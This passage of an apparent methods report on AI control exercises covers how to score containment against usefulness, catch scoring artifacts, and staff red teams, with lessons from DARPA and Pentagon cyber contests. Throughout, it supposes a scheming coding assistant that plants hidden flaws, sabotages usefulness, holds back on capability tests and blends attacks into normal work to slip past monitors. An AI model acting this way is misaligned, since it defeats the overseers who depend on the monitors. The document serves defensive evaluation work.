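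Under this formula, the weight sets both how many points a service can earn and how steeply downtime reduces them. A ten-point service that was up 90 per cent of the time earned about eight points, losing a fifth of its value, while the 1,000-point service lost half. In 2021 the organisers switched to an S-shaped curve, on the theory that users hardly notice a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and finally do not care whether a service works 5 or 10 per cent of the time. Mäses and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether real users feel this way. For a coding assistant, a straight line is a sensible default until there is evidence of how developers react to blocked work.

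A total score can also hide how a team earned it. Mäses and colleagues compare three teams with very similar final scores. Two kept their services running well but let more attacks through, while the third stopped many more attacks but lost uptime, probably because of its own precautions. This difference may not matter much when awarding a prize, but a company choosing a defence would want to know about it.

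### Four defences and the price of harm

Suppose the company with the coding assistant is now comparing four new defences, A to D. Defence A lets everything through, Defence B blocks everything, and C and D are serious candidates.

| Defence | Usefulness | Containment | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.72 | 0.736 |
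| D | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.66 | 0.672 |

Both the sum and the product rank C first. Neither includes how much damage a successful attack would do, so C would come first whether an attack took an hour to repair or ruined the company.

To include it, let *s* be the expected harm per task if nothing is contained, measured in task values. If a finished task is worth $100 and an undefended assistant would cause an average of $200 of harm per task, *s* is 2. The score is then:

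> score = usefulness − *s* × (1 − containment)

C scores 0.92 − 0.20*s* and D scores 0.70 − 0.04*s*. D is 0.22 less useful than C but causes 0.16*s* less harm, so it scores higher than C when *s* exceeds 0.22 ÷ 0.16, or 1.375. B always scores zero, so it beats D when *s* exceeds 0.70 ÷ 0.04, or 17.5. Having no defence is best when *s* is below 0.1.

| Expected harm per task (*s*) | Best defence |
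|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | A: let everything through |
| 0.1 to 1.375 | C |
| 1.375 to 17.5 | D |
| Above 17.5 | B: block everything |

So any of the four defences can win, and the exercise alone can't determine which one the company should choose. Adding the two rates isn't neutral, because it ranks the defences exactly as this formula does when *s* is 1. Anyone who does so has assumed that the harm an uncontained model does per task equals the value of one task. Giving containment 60 per cent of the weight instead of half would be enough to put D first.

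The product has a different weakness, which is that it understates differences in harm. C lets through 20 attacks in 100 and D only four, so the company would suffer five times as much harm with C. But D's containment is only 1.2 times C's, and the product reflects only that ratio. The problem grows as the defences approach perfect containment. Going from 98 to 99 per cent halves the harm but raises the product by only about 1 per cent.

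Nobody will know *s* precisely, since it depends on how often the model attacks as well as on the damage. If a hidden flaw costs $1 million and a task is worth $100, D overtakes C when the model attacks more than once in about 7,300 tasks, and B overtakes D at about once in 570. The company can make a reasonable guess at the cost of a flaw, but it has very little evidence for estimating how often the model attacks.

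Taking the attack frequency from the exercise would be a bad mistake, because the red team deliberately attacks unrealistically often. On the example day described earlier, it made one attack for every eight tasks. At that rate, *s* would be 1,250 and blocking everything would win easily.

Iannacone and Bridges propose a more detailed score of the same type, which adds up the cost of breaches, labour and equipment in dollars. They admit that the inputs are hard to estimate, but argue that similar tools will still be ranked correctly if every tool is scored with the same inputs. That is too optimistic for defences like C and D, which make different trade-offs, because an error in *s* affects them unequally and can reverse their order. Iannacone and Bridges also advise varying the uncertain inputs to see how the results change, which is safer. Assumptions about attacks matter most in their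 model, where replacing the cost of an average breach with that of a very large one could change a total by around $100 million.

The formula also adds harms together, so ten small losses count as much as one loss ten times the size. That is reasonable for bugs the company can repair. If a single successful attack could do irreparable damage, the company should set a minimum level of containment for that outcome, and no amount of usefulness should make up for missing it.

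### Fixing the budgets first

A blue team can make its monitor catch more attacks by letting it flag more actions. If one team sends its reviewers 100 flags a day and another sends 1,000, the difference in their containment rates will mostly reflect how much reviewer time they used. The organisers should therefore cap the false-alarm rate and the hours of human review before the exercise begins.

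For the coding assistant, the review budget might be 20 hours a day, enough for 240 flags at five minutes each. The rules also need to cover any flags beyond that limit. The blue team could let the flagged action through, at the risk of missing an attack, or hold it until the next day, which lowers usefulness. Either is acceptable if the team chooses in advance and any missed attacks or lost usefulness count in its score.

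A detector that Iannacone and Bridges built earlier shows how much false alarms can cost. It looks for unusual network traffic, and in a test it detected all of a simulated attack with a false-alarm rate of only 2.84 per cent. But it classifies traffic every 30 seconds, so at that rate it would produce about 2,450 false alarms a month. Iannacone and Bridges put the cost of checking an alarm at $80, assuming ten minutes of a junior analyst's time and, in half of cases, two more hours from someone senior. The false alarms would cost about $196,000 a month, while one attack a month that took ten minutes to stop would cost about $13,000 without the detector. They expected that adjusting the detector would remove most of the false alarms.

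With the budgets fixed, the organisers should report containment and usefulness separately. A total is optional, and it should come with the harm assumption behind it. The most helpful form is a range, because readers can then apply their own estimate:

> Defence D contained 96 per cent of attacks and preserved 70 per cent of ordinary work. It used 20 hours of human review a day and had a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. It is the best of the four defences if the expected harm per task, without containment, is between 1.4 and 17.5 times the value of a task.

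### Partial credit and severity

Some attacks do more harm the longer they last. Iannacone and Bridges designed the scoring for a planned contest between intrusion detectors to reflect this. The cost of an attack rises towards $14,800 and reaches half of that after five minutes, but stopping the attack within 90 seconds keeps its cost below $10. In their simulation with 12 attacks, a detector that took 90 seconds and used little data cost about $11,000 in total. One that took 15 seconds but needed much more data cost about $12,300, and a detector that never raised an alarm cost $159,000.

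Extra credit for faster detection makes sense if the assistant is copying customer records, because more records are lost each minute. A hidden flaw does no harm until the company releases the code, so catching it an hour before release should earn as much credit as catching it immediately.

Containment should count only whether an attack caused harm, because awarding points for each stage prevented can give the same score to defences that prevent different amounts of harm. Suppose that attacks have four stages and cause harm only if they run to the end, and that the blue team loses a quarter of the points for each stage the attacker completes. One defence stops every attack after the second stage. Another stops half of the attacks at the start and lets the other half run to the end. Both get 50 per cent, although the first has prevented all harm and the second only half of it. The referees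 should still record how far each attack got, because the blue team can use this to improve the defence.

Some contests limit how many points a failing defence can lose. At NECCDL, a US student contest, a blue team can lose no more than half of the points available for its other work to successful attacks, and it can win some of them back by writing a good incident report. This presumably keeps a losing team interested, but in a test of control measures, such a limit would hide the difference between a defence that failed often and one that failed every time.

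The case for severity weights is stronger, since leaking one test file is less harmful than getting a back door into released code. Suppose the red team makes 40 attacks aimed at minor harm and ten aimed at severe harm, and the organisers count a severe attack as ten minor ones. One defence stops 38 of the minor attacks and two of the severe ones, while another stops 30 minor attacks and all ten severe ones. Without weights, both score 80 per cent, because each stops 40 of the 50 attacks. With weights, the first scores 41 per cent and the second 93 per cent.

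That describes the two defences better, but it depends heavily on the factor of ten and on the outcome of only ten attacks. People who do not work on the defence should set both the weights and the estimate of the threat before the exercise starts. The weights should also reflect expected harm. Iannacone and Bridges describe a 1999 contest for intrusion detectors, the KDD Cup, whose organisers weighted some errors more heavily than others, apparently to compensate for the uneven numbers of attacks of each type. The organisers never discussed how much harm a missed attack or a false alarm would do.

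Locked Shields used to combine performance and importance in a single mark for written work. A team might get 1,600 points for one task and 350 for another, and without the maximums a reader couldn't tell that the first was half marks and the second nearly perfect. Evaluators now grade everything from 0 to 12, and the system applies the weights afterwards. Control exercises should also separate the two by publishing how many attacks were contained for each forbidden outcome, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

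### Whether the teams should see the formula

The designers of the Cyber Grand Challenge published their scoring formula but were vague about how they measured performance. DARPA's guide for the teams, *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, described only approximate measurements and warned that the real ones would be more precise. Teams could learn more from their scores in practice events. Price and colleagues explain that the vagueness was partly meant to stop teams from gaming the score. They came to regret it because some teams misunderstood what the organisers were measuring and optimised for the wrong thing.

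Mäses and colleagues, who have helped to organise Locked Shields, argue that hiding some details gives the organisers room to keep players motivated and to deal with surprises, such as a team that has found a loophole. The players seem less keen on this. Of the 238 blue-team members who answered a survey in 2022, only about 30 commented on the scoring, but 42 per cent of their comments were about clarity or transparency. When the organisers held back the overall ranking in 2021, most teams posted their totals in the general chat.

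For an AI control exercise, the Challenge designers have the better argument. Flexible scoring lets the referees change the result after seeing who is winning. A blue team that does not know how the organisers weigh usefulness against containment also has to guess where to set its monitor's thresholds, and may score poorly only because it guessed wrong.

But organisers can publish the formula without publishing every check. Locked Shields disguises the automatic visitors that test whether services are up. Pihelgas explains that a blue team that recognised them could let them in and shut everyone else out. The organisers change the visitors' network addresses every five to ten minutes and vary the time between visits. Some teams have also put up dummy services that respond to a simple check but do nothing else. The organisers catch these with more thorough checks that behave like real customers,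 for instance by logging in to an online shop, buying something and confirming that the order went through.

Other contests already divide the information this way. ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide* tells teams in a defence contest that automatic service checks run every five minutes and make up 20 per cent of the score. NECCDL does not disclose how many points each task is worth.

Both teams should know the scoring formula, the budgets, the harm assumption and the weight of each broad category of harm, while the tasks stay secret. If the white team needs discretion to handle accidents such as a network failure, it can write down in advance the grounds for cancelling an attack, and publish the score with and without the cancelled attacks.

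## Finding scoring artifacts before they decide the result

Seven automatic systems competed in the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Using DARPA's published data, fuzyll (2016) calculated in *the only winning move* that a system that connected to the contest and then did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, which could have won it the $750,000 prize for third place. Mechanical Phish came third with 254,452, and Mayhem won with 270,042.

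A *scoring artifact* is a difference in scores that comes from the rules or the measurements rather than the quality of the defence. Organisers can look for artifacts by working out what a player who takes no action would score, which is called the *do-nothing baseline*.

Under the Challenge's formula, an idle player earned 200 points a round for each program that nobody broke into and 100 for each program that somebody broke into. In fuzyll's calculation, the idle player lost the extra 100 whenever any team's attack on that program worked against any rival. Over all 96 rounds, a perfect player could have earned 568,800 points, and even Mayhem got less than half of that.

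### Why doing nothing paid

A team normally lost 200 points for the round of downtime needed to patch a program, but only 100 for each round in which the program was broken into. Even a perfect patch therefore had to prevent two rounds of successful attacks to make up for the downtime. Price and colleagues report that the teams proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable, so patching the other 62 usually lost points and saved none. If the organisers had kept their own attacks in the final and broken into every unpatched program in every round, the idle player would have earned only 142,200 points, although the real teams would also have lost points wherever they had not patched.

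The designers imposed the round of downtime partly so that rivals could inspect each new patch for flaws. They later found no case of a team exploiting a flaw accidentally introduced by another team's patch. Team Shellphish avoided running its heavier analysis on rivals' patched programs for fear that they contained code that would crash or clog its tools (*Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017). The rule heavily penalized patching and achieved little of its purpose.

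Fuzyll's analysis has two caveats. It relies on the organisers' round scores, which fuzyll could not fully audit. Also, some attacks may have failed against every rival because all of them had patched, but would have worked against a player that never patched.

Team Shellphish, which built Mechanical Phish, made its own, stricter calculation, in which the idle player lost points for a program in every round after any team had broken into it. The idle player still came third, with 255,678 points. The team also doubts that many attacks went unseen, because Mayhem patched only ten programs and remained an easy target. Neither calculation includes the points that rivals would have gained from a player that never patched. In the stricter one, the idle player led the real third-placed system by only about 1,200 points, so its exact rank is uncertain, but it would clearly have been competitive with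 systems that took months to build.

Mechanical Phish was technically one of the best of these. It made more successful attacks than any other finalist, and rivals broke into fewer of its programs than of anyone else's. Its builders had guessed that about 70 per cent of the programs would be broken into, so they had it patch everything, which cost around 17,000 points in downtime. They later calculated how it would have done with other strategies:

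| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, and patch everything (the actual result) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Attack, and patch each program only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |

So the contest was meant to encourage automatic patching, but patching everything was the worst of the four strategies. Mayhem, the winner, was offline for most of the second half, and it did no better than the idle player over the last two-thirds of the final. According to fuzyll's round-by-round figures, it led the idle player by about 11,700 points after 30 rounds and by 11,542 at the end.

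fuzyll nevertheless considers the design solid and attributes the result to the difficulty of the task and the immaturity of the systems. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* also defends the organisers, on the grounds that the idle player's rank depended on the scores that the teams happened to get. They could not have known those scores. But they could have calculated what an idle player would earn if attacks were common and if they were rare. Counting each program once per round, rivals broke in about 18 per cent of the time, which gave the idle player an average of 182 points out of a possible 400. At 70 per cent it would have averaged 130 and finished with about 185,000. Trying both figures would have shown that the contest worked properly only if the attackers were good.

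### Loopholes that players find

Price and colleagues describe several other unintended strategies. One team wrote attacks that first scored and then left the rival's computer running an endless loop, which could slow the rival's other services and reduce their availability scores. The organisers had limited the number of attacks to stop teams from flooding each other with traffic, but the limit did not prevent this. They did not measure whether any team lost points as a result.

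In a control exercise, the red team could have the coding assistant submit a lot of slow, pointless work to lower the blue team's measured usefulness. A real scheming model might do this too, so the organisers shouldn't just ban it. Instead, they can list it as a forbidden outcome and measure usefulness separately, on days when the red team isn't playing.

Failed attacks carried no penalty in the Challenge. A team could launch ten per round against each of a rival's programs, and some teams sent generic attacks when they had no better ones. One team's system guessed at a secret value and was right once. At least twice, it replaced a working attack with a failed guess.

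Unlimited attempts can distort a containment rate in either direction. Suppose the red team makes 50 serious attacks, of which the defence stops 40, and 150 careless ones, all of which it stops. The careless attacks raise containment from 80 to 95 per cent, although the defence is no better. But if they use up the reviewers' time, more of the serious attacks may get through. The organisers can limit the problem by capping the number of attempts. They can also have the red team declare in its sealed notes which attacks are only distractions, then leave those out of the containment rate while still counting the review time they use.

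The Challenge's programs were so small that a minor change could greatly increase their memory use or running time in percentage terms. To soften this effect, the organisers padded each program with a PDF file and a calculation that checked it. Teams could discover during testing that the padding did nothing useful, delete it, and use the savings to offset the overhead of generic defences that the performance penalty should have discouraged. Easy tasks could act as padding in a control exercise. If 300 of the assistant's 400 tasks are trivial, a defence that ruins half of the difficult ones still preserves 87.5 per cent of the assistant's usefulness score. Organisers should choose tasks in the same proportions as real work and report results for the difficult ones separately.

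Another team put a decoy in most of its patched programs, a flaw that was easy to find but impossible to reach on the contest's computers. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Price and colleagues call this an effective countermeasure, and decoys can be a legitimate defence for an AI developer too. But this one worked because the contest's hardware behaved differently from the analysis tools that teams commonly used. Before crediting a decoy, the referees should ask whether it would also fool an attacker in the real deployment.

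Student defence contests have a longer history of such tricks, and their organisers have had to learn how people pass an automatic check without providing the service it is meant to test. The dummy services at Locked Shields were one example, and most of the others have a close equivalent in AI control.

| Trick in a student contest | Equivalent in a control exercise | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
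| Replace a working website with saved copies of the pages that the checker visits | Accept code that passes the known tests but does nothing else | Keep some tests secret and have people use the finished work |
| Recognise the checker and answer only its requests | Apply looser rules to tasks that seem to be there to measure usefulness | Use the same kinds of task to measure usefulness and containment |
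| Switch services on only when a check is due | Tighten the monitor only when attacks seem likely | Choose the times at random and record every change of settings |
| Restore the system from a saved copy every hour, whether or not anyone has broken in | Restart the assistant and discard its work every hour | Include long tasks that build on earlier work |
| Hand in a stock incident report | Flag actions without giving a specific reason | Ask the reviewer to identify the harmful action |

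Some of these may be sensible defences in a milder form. A company might well restart its assistant regularly to limit what a scheming model can prepare. The blue team deserves credit for such a measure if the referees judge that a competent company would keep it after the exercise and that people could still do their ordinary work with it.

### Attacks that the data give away

The DARPA-sponsored evaluations of intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999 had a different weakness, which was in their data. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the 1999 evaluation. Eight sites took part, and the organisers launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types in a simulation of a small government site's network.

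To test whether artifacts of the simulation revealed the attacks, Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, built a detector that should have been useless. It examined a single byte in the first packet of each incoming connection and raised an alarm at any value it had not seen during training on attack-free traffic. The best version, which used only the third byte of the sender's IP address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45 per cent) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original evaluation had detected between 40 and 55 per cent of the attacks they were designed to find.

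Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, and this version of the detector found no attacks at all. The simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, while the real traffic came from almost 25,000. A new address was therefore a strong sign of an attack in the simulation, but a real public website gets new visitors all the time. In many of the attacks, a counter in the packet header was also one lower than in normal traffic, probably because the organisers had generated attacks and normal traffic on different machines.

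More serious detectors had benefited too. Mahoney and Chan tested five, allowing each 100 false alarms. With real traffic mixed in, the best one's detections fell from 128 to 41, and the next best's from 87 to 30. The order of the five stayed the same, so the original scores would have been good enough for an organiser who only wanted to rank them, but badly misleading for a buyer who wanted to know how many attacks a detector would catch. The real traffic came from a single server and may have contained some attacks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

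McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, had already criticised the organisers for publishing no evidence that detectors would raise as many false alarms on the simulated traffic as on real traffic. As far as he could tell, they had not run a pilot study. Lighter traffic gives detectors fewer chances to raise false alarms, and McHugh estimated that the simulated base usually carried a few tens of kilobits per second, though it supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second.

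McHugh also noticed that nearly all the 1998 attacks, apart from scans, targeted a handful of machines. An entrant could have reduced its false alarms by ignoring the other machines, and the rules did not clearly forbid this, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing it. According to KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, researchers kept using the data for years after these criticisms because they had nothing better.

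A monitor in a control exercise could learn to recognise staged attacks in the same way. Suppose the coding assistant does the honest work and four engineers write the attacks. The engineers write shorter comments, name variables differently, and work from nine to five. If the blue team tunes its monitor on practice rounds, the monitor may learn to flag code written by people during office hours. It would do very well in the exercise but miss a scheming model, whose harmful code would look like the rest of its work.

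The organisers can check for this with a detector as crude as Mahoney and Chan's. They give it one superficial feature at a time, such as the length of a change, the time of day or the number of comments, and test whether it can separate attacks from honest work. If it does much better than chance, that feature is worth investigating. The organisers can have the red team do some honest tasks as well, so that human authorship no longer reveals an attack. They can also have the same AI model rewrite the comments and formatting in both kinds of work, and spread the attacks over the whole day.

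Not every easy cue is an artifact, however. Mahoney and Chan accepted a detection as legitimate if the attack required the unusual feature. For example, one attack used forged sender addresses, and their one-byte detector could still find it in the mixed traffic. Organisers should remove a cue from the test if a scheming model could remove it without weakening the attack. Removing other cues would make the defence look worse than it is.

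### Detection rates without false alarms

DARPA's evaluations counted false alarms, although the clean traffic made them too rare. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, did not test for false alarms in its best-known product tests until 2024. In these tests, MITRE re-enacts the methods of known hacking groups against commercial security products and publishes what each product detects. For years before the change, a product could raise alarms at harmless activity without affecting its published detections, and vendors advertised detection rates of 100 per cent.

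In the earlier example of 10,000 actions and 50 attacks, a monitor that flagged everything would also detect 100 per cent of the attacks. At five minutes a flag, its reviewers would need 833 hours to check one day's flags.

Counting false alarms helps only if the harmless actions are realistic. An assistant that only fixes spelling mistakes will rarely trigger any monitor. Real work includes deleting old logs, changing permissions and handling passwords, and a monitor has to tell these apart from attacks. The organisers should take such actions from the company's records where they can, and report the false-alarm rate for them separately.

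### Rehearsing the exercise

Organisers can find most of these problems in a rehearsal, while they can still change the rules. Price and colleagues recommend testing any scoring formula with simple imaginary players, as they did with their own. In a control exercise only the red team attacks, so the imaginary players are slightly different. Running these players on the real tasks, rather than only calculating their scores, also helps because some artifacts come from the tasks and not the formula.

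| Imaginary player | Expected result | What a different result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing defence: lets every action through | Usefulness 100%, containment 0% | Some attacks fail without any defence |
| Block-everything defence | Usefulness 0%, containment 100% | Some tasks count as finished although nobody did them, or the referees count blocked attacks as successes |
| Random defence: sends 240 of 10,000 actions to reviewers, chosen at random | Containment of about 2.4% at most | Attacks involve several actions, or honest and harmful actions are unevenly mixed |
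| Attack-only red team: attacks at every opportunity, with no disguise | The defence stops nearly everything | The monitor is not working, or the referees are misjudging outcomes |

The do-nothing run is the most important. If 15 of the red team's 50 attacks contain mistakes and would fail anyway, the do-nothing defence has a containment rate of 30 per cent. A real defence credited with stopping 40 of the 50, including those 15, would have stopped only 25 of the 35 attacks that could have done harm, or 71 per cent instead of 80. The organisers should try each reference attack without a defence before the exercise, and repair or discard any that fail. They can't do this in advance for free play, but they can replay the attacks afterwards with the defence switched off.

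The random defence is useful because its score is often higher than people expect. If each attack takes ten actions and a reviewer would recognise any one of them, flagging 2.4 per cent of actions at random catches about 22 per cent of attacks. A monitor that catches 30 per cent at the same flagging rate is only about 8 percentage points better than random.

The organisers should also calculate the results under several reasonable scoring rules, which they choose before they know who is winning. The 2016 final shows how much this can matter. These are Team Shellphish's figures for the three prize-winners:

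| Measure | Mayhem | Xandra | Mechanical Phish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score | 270,042 | 262,036 | 254,452 |
| Successful attacks on rivals | 187 | 214 | 402 |
| Break-ins suffered (each program counted once per round) | 160 | 61 | 68 |

Each of the three systems beats the other two on one measure. Mayhem won the contest but ranked sixth of seven on the other two measures. *Xandra*, an account of the runner-up by its builders, ranks the system first in security and second in availability. If the scoring had left out the bonus for attacking rivals, which a control exercise doesn't need, Xandra would probably have come first. Readers can be fairly confident in a ranking that stays the same under every reasonable scoring rule. If the ranking changes, the organisers should publish the different rankings and the reasons for preferring one.

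Repeating a measurement shows how large a difference must be to mean anything. Price and colleagues wanted the same round with the same inputs to produce the same scores. They took great care to control random events, but elapsed time was especially hard to measure consistently. Team Shellphish compared availability scores for the first round of each program, before anyone could have patched it. All teams were running identical programs, yet their averages ranged from 0.9824, for Mechanical Phish, to 0.9985. If the luckiest and unluckiest teams had swapped averages, the gap between them would have changed by about 3.2 per cent of the total score, more than the difference between second and third place.

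Measurements of different services also affected each other. In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched one program, and the performance of all its other patched programs then dropped sharply. It responded by withdrawing all its patches. Its score fell from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next. DARPA announced the winner the day after the final but, according to DARPA (2016), awarded third place only two days later, after an extended check.

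Organisers can test a control exercise by entering the same defence twice under different names. If the two copies score 78 and 83 per cent, a three-point lead over a rival means very little. Organisers can rerun most automated parts many times, but people remember attacks they have seen, so the second copy needs different reviewers. The gap between the scores then includes differences between reviewers as well as measurement error.

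Before the main exercise, the organisers should write down the result they expect from each imaginary player and each real defence, preferably as a range. They should also guess how many attacks will succeed, since the value of doing nothing depended so heavily on that number in 2016. People tend to look for mistakes in disappointing results and accept pleasing ones. With a written forecast that a defence will contain 70 to 85 per cent of attacks, the organisers will scrutinise a result of 98 per cent as closely as one of 40. The referees can go through a sample of the stopped attacks and ask what gave each one away. If it was usually the time of day, the organisers have to correct the test and run it again.

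Any rehearsal will miss some artifacts, and outsiders can find them only if they have the data. fuzyll could calculate the idle player's score because DARPA had released the results of every attack in every round. *SoK* (2026) reports that DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, is making even more public, including the finalists' systems, the challenges and the infrastructure. An AI developer has good reason to keep secret the attacks that work against its safeguards, but it can publish the scores for each attempt and give the technical details only to an outside auditor.

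## Staffing the red team

The result of even a well-rehearsed exercise depends on the attackers' skill as well as the defence. If a red team gets 10 of its 50 attacks through, containment is 80 per cent, but a better team might have got 25 through the same defence, lowering containment to 50 per cent. Organisers therefore have to compare the red team's strength with that of the scheming model it represents and that of any red teams attacking rival defences.

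A mismatch in skill between the red team and the model can distort both safety estimates and comparisons between defences. Suppose two defences would stop 60 and 50 per cent of a scheming model's attacks. If a red team weaker than the model attacks both and measures 90 and 80 per cent, the company will rank them correctly but think both are much safer than they are. If a red team as good as the model attacks the better defence and the weak team attacks the other, the scores are 60 and 80 per cent, and the company picks the wrong one. A red team that is too strong makes defences look less safe than they are, so the company may reject one that would have been good enough.

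A weak red team may also be weaker in some areas than others, which can distort the results for some defences more than others. If nobody on the team understands access permissions, the exercise will overestimate a defence based on permissions more than one based on a monitor.

### The Pentagon's red teams

The US Defense Department has long had trouble finding attackers who are skilled enough. Its operational testing office, DOT&E, funds red teams that attack military networks during exercises and play hackers working for hostile states. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that the office's fiscal year 2018 assessments found a continuing gap between these teams and advanced attackers. A year later the gap was widening, according to DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity*. Most teams operated at the level of a moderate threat or below, and none could routinely match an advanced state. Several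 certified teams had lost so much skill that the office could no longer use them effectively. The office warned that red teams that didn't represent real attackers might give commanders and network owners "a false sense of confidence".

The gap was still large in fiscal year 2022, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, and private companies were hiring away experienced operators with higher salaries and remote work. The newest report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), is less blunt. It calls for fully staffed red teams trained in emerging methods of attack, and lists cloud systems, radio links and AI among the subjects in which test teams need more expertise.

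It also mentions that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access to networks. That could mean that the defences have improved, that the attackers have fallen behind, or both. In the 2022 assessments, red teams at two or more headquarters could make no progress even after the organisers had given them access. These networks were probably safe against moderate attackers, but the result is little evidence of how well they would withstand a state. A developer whose containment rate rises from one year to the next can tell whether its defences have improved or its red team has fallen behind only if it has measured the red team separately.

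DOT&E makes these complaints in reports that also ask for more resources, and it keeps many of the details classified, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is. But the basic finding is easier to believe because DOT&E is criticising teams it funds and relies on.

In its 2022 assessment, DOT&E divided the gap into five parts. Each part has an equivalent when people or a weaker AI model play the role of a stronger model.

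| Pentagon red teams' weakness | Equivalent in a control exercise | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time on the network | The model works there every day, while the red team has 200 hours | Let the team study the systems and old records for weeks before its attacks count |
| Limited tools | People cannot draft and test hundreds of versions of an attack overnight | Give them AI models and enough computing power |
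| Weaker tactics | People have to guess how the model would hide, and a weaker model may miss its best ideas | Recruit people who have studied the model, and collect ideas from several models |
| Unrealistic rules of engagement | The white team forbids steps that a scheming model would take | Allow those steps inside the sealed copy |
| No plan for a whole campaign | The team makes 50 separate attacks, while the model could combine small steps from many tasks | Let some attacks run over many tasks and days |

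DOT&E has tried to fix the shortage of time by letting some red teams stay on networks for much longer than the usual one- or two-week exercise. In 2019, teams on these longer operations found several critical weaknesses that earlier work had missed. The longer operations also let a team use access gained in one part of the world to attack in another, as a state attacker would.

The rules of engagement have been harder to change. In 2022 most exercises put training first and seldom let the red team cause disruption that would test the defenders. Commanders were still cautious in 2025, though they allowed controlled, low-impact effects. An AI developer can allow disruption more easily because its red team works on a copy of the system, where deleting a log or breaking a service hurts no one.

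Intelligence agencies watch real state hackers, so the Pentagon has some record of how they work, although secrecy limits how much of it reaches the red teams. An AI developer has no such record, but it can give the red team and the model the same harmless tasks, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar code or planning a long project, and compare the results. If the model does in an hour what takes the team a day, 200 hours is a small budget. The real gap may be larger, because the model may hold back on these tasks.

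The developer can also attack the same defence with red teams of increasing strength. If containment is 95 per cent against two junior engineers, 85 per cent against four senior ones, and 65 per cent against the same senior engineers assisted by the best available model, it would probably fall further against a stronger attacker. Three results near 90 per cent would be more reassuring, although a stronger attacker might still find a weakness that all three teams missed.

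### How attackers differ

The Tularosa study offers some evidence on how professional attackers behave when they all face the same network. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), a survey of research on misleading attackers, reports that 130 red team members took part. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (Major, Souza and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Participants spent two days attacking copies of the same simulated network, some with decoys and some without. In each case, the researchers told some participants that there might be deception and told others nothing, which made four groups, including a control group with neither decoys nor a warning. The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens, network traffic and alarms, and collected cognitive tests, questionnaires and demographic details.

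According to the survey, participants who knew about the deception took much longer to act. Major and colleagues report that participants whose network had decoys sent less data to the real targets. Those who had also received the warning used a compromised administrator account less than the control group.

The clearest finding about individual differences is that red-team members who believed someone was deceiving them were more likely to become frustrated and to express confusion and self-doubt. It is hard to tell whether the belief unsettled them or whether people who were already struggling started to suspect a trick.

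The briefing can change how strongly a red team attacks. If one team hears a rumour that its target is full of decoys and another hears nothing, the first may work more slowly even if both are equally skilled. Organisers should give every red team the same written briefing, apart from the description of the defence itself. Afterwards, they should ask each team what it believed about the defence.

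Tularosa did not measure how much red teams vary in strength. It did not compare teams, and each participant worked under only one of the four conditions. A good result could therefore reflect skill or a lucky start, and nobody can tell whether the same person would have done well against a different defence. Organisers who want that figure have to measure the variation in their own exercise.

Recruits may differ from one round of an exercise to the next, which can distort comparisons between rounds. In a newer experiment, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), participants spent two days trying to break into a small business network and take valuable data. In two of the three rounds, the researchers had planted "triggers" in the network, features meant to influence the attackers' decisions. These rounds took place in July to September 2024 and February to March 2025,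 with the control round between them, in November and December. This order gives some protection against mistaking a steady change in the recruits for an effect of the triggers. But the researchers also improved their equipment after the first round, which makes it harder to compare with the other two.

A company could easily create a worse version of this problem by testing one defence in spring and a competing defence in autumn, each time with whichever engineers were free. It would do better to recruit all the attackers at once and assign them to defences at random.

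Random assignment cannot help when the attackers are also the defenders, because none of them faces its own attacks. Mechanical Phish was the most successful attacker in DARPA's 2016 contest, and every other finalist had to defend against it. Mechanical Phish did not, so the low number of break-ins it suffered probably makes its defence look a little better than it was.

### The same attacks for every defence

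Many cyber exercises deal with unequal attackers by taking away most of their freedom. In the Czech national exercises, for example, the red team follows a predefined attack scenario so that every blue team faces an equal load. The red team cannot focus on a blue team that annoys it or give up early on one that defends well.

Even when people follow the same script, some carry it out more skilfully than others. In a control exercise, a program can replay the attacks exactly, which should make the attacks each defence faces more equal than any human team could. But if a defence blocks the second step of an attack, the recorded third step may make no sense. The organisers can prepare a few branches, such as one alternative route for each step that a defence is likely to block, and give every defence the same branches.

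Even a script with branches can't adapt as a real attacker would, so the result tends to overstate how well the defence would work against one. The result also depends on who wrote the script. Someone who helped build one of the defences may unintentionally write attacks that avoid its weak points.

The best compromise is to run the reference attacks first and then give the red team a period of free play against the unchanged defence. The organisers should give the red team the reference attacks and their results when free play begins. This gives every team the same starting point and helps reveal weak teams.

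| Reference attacks | Free play | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The defence stops most | The defence stops most | The defence is strong, or both sets of attacks are weak |
| The defence stops most | Many succeed | The defence copes with known attacks but not with an attacker who adapts |
| Many succeed | Many succeed | The defence is weak |
| Many succeed | The defence stops most | The red team did badly, because it could have repeated the attacks that worked |

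The last explanation assumes that the human reviewers have not learned to recognise the reference attacks. If they have, the organisers need new reviewers for free play.

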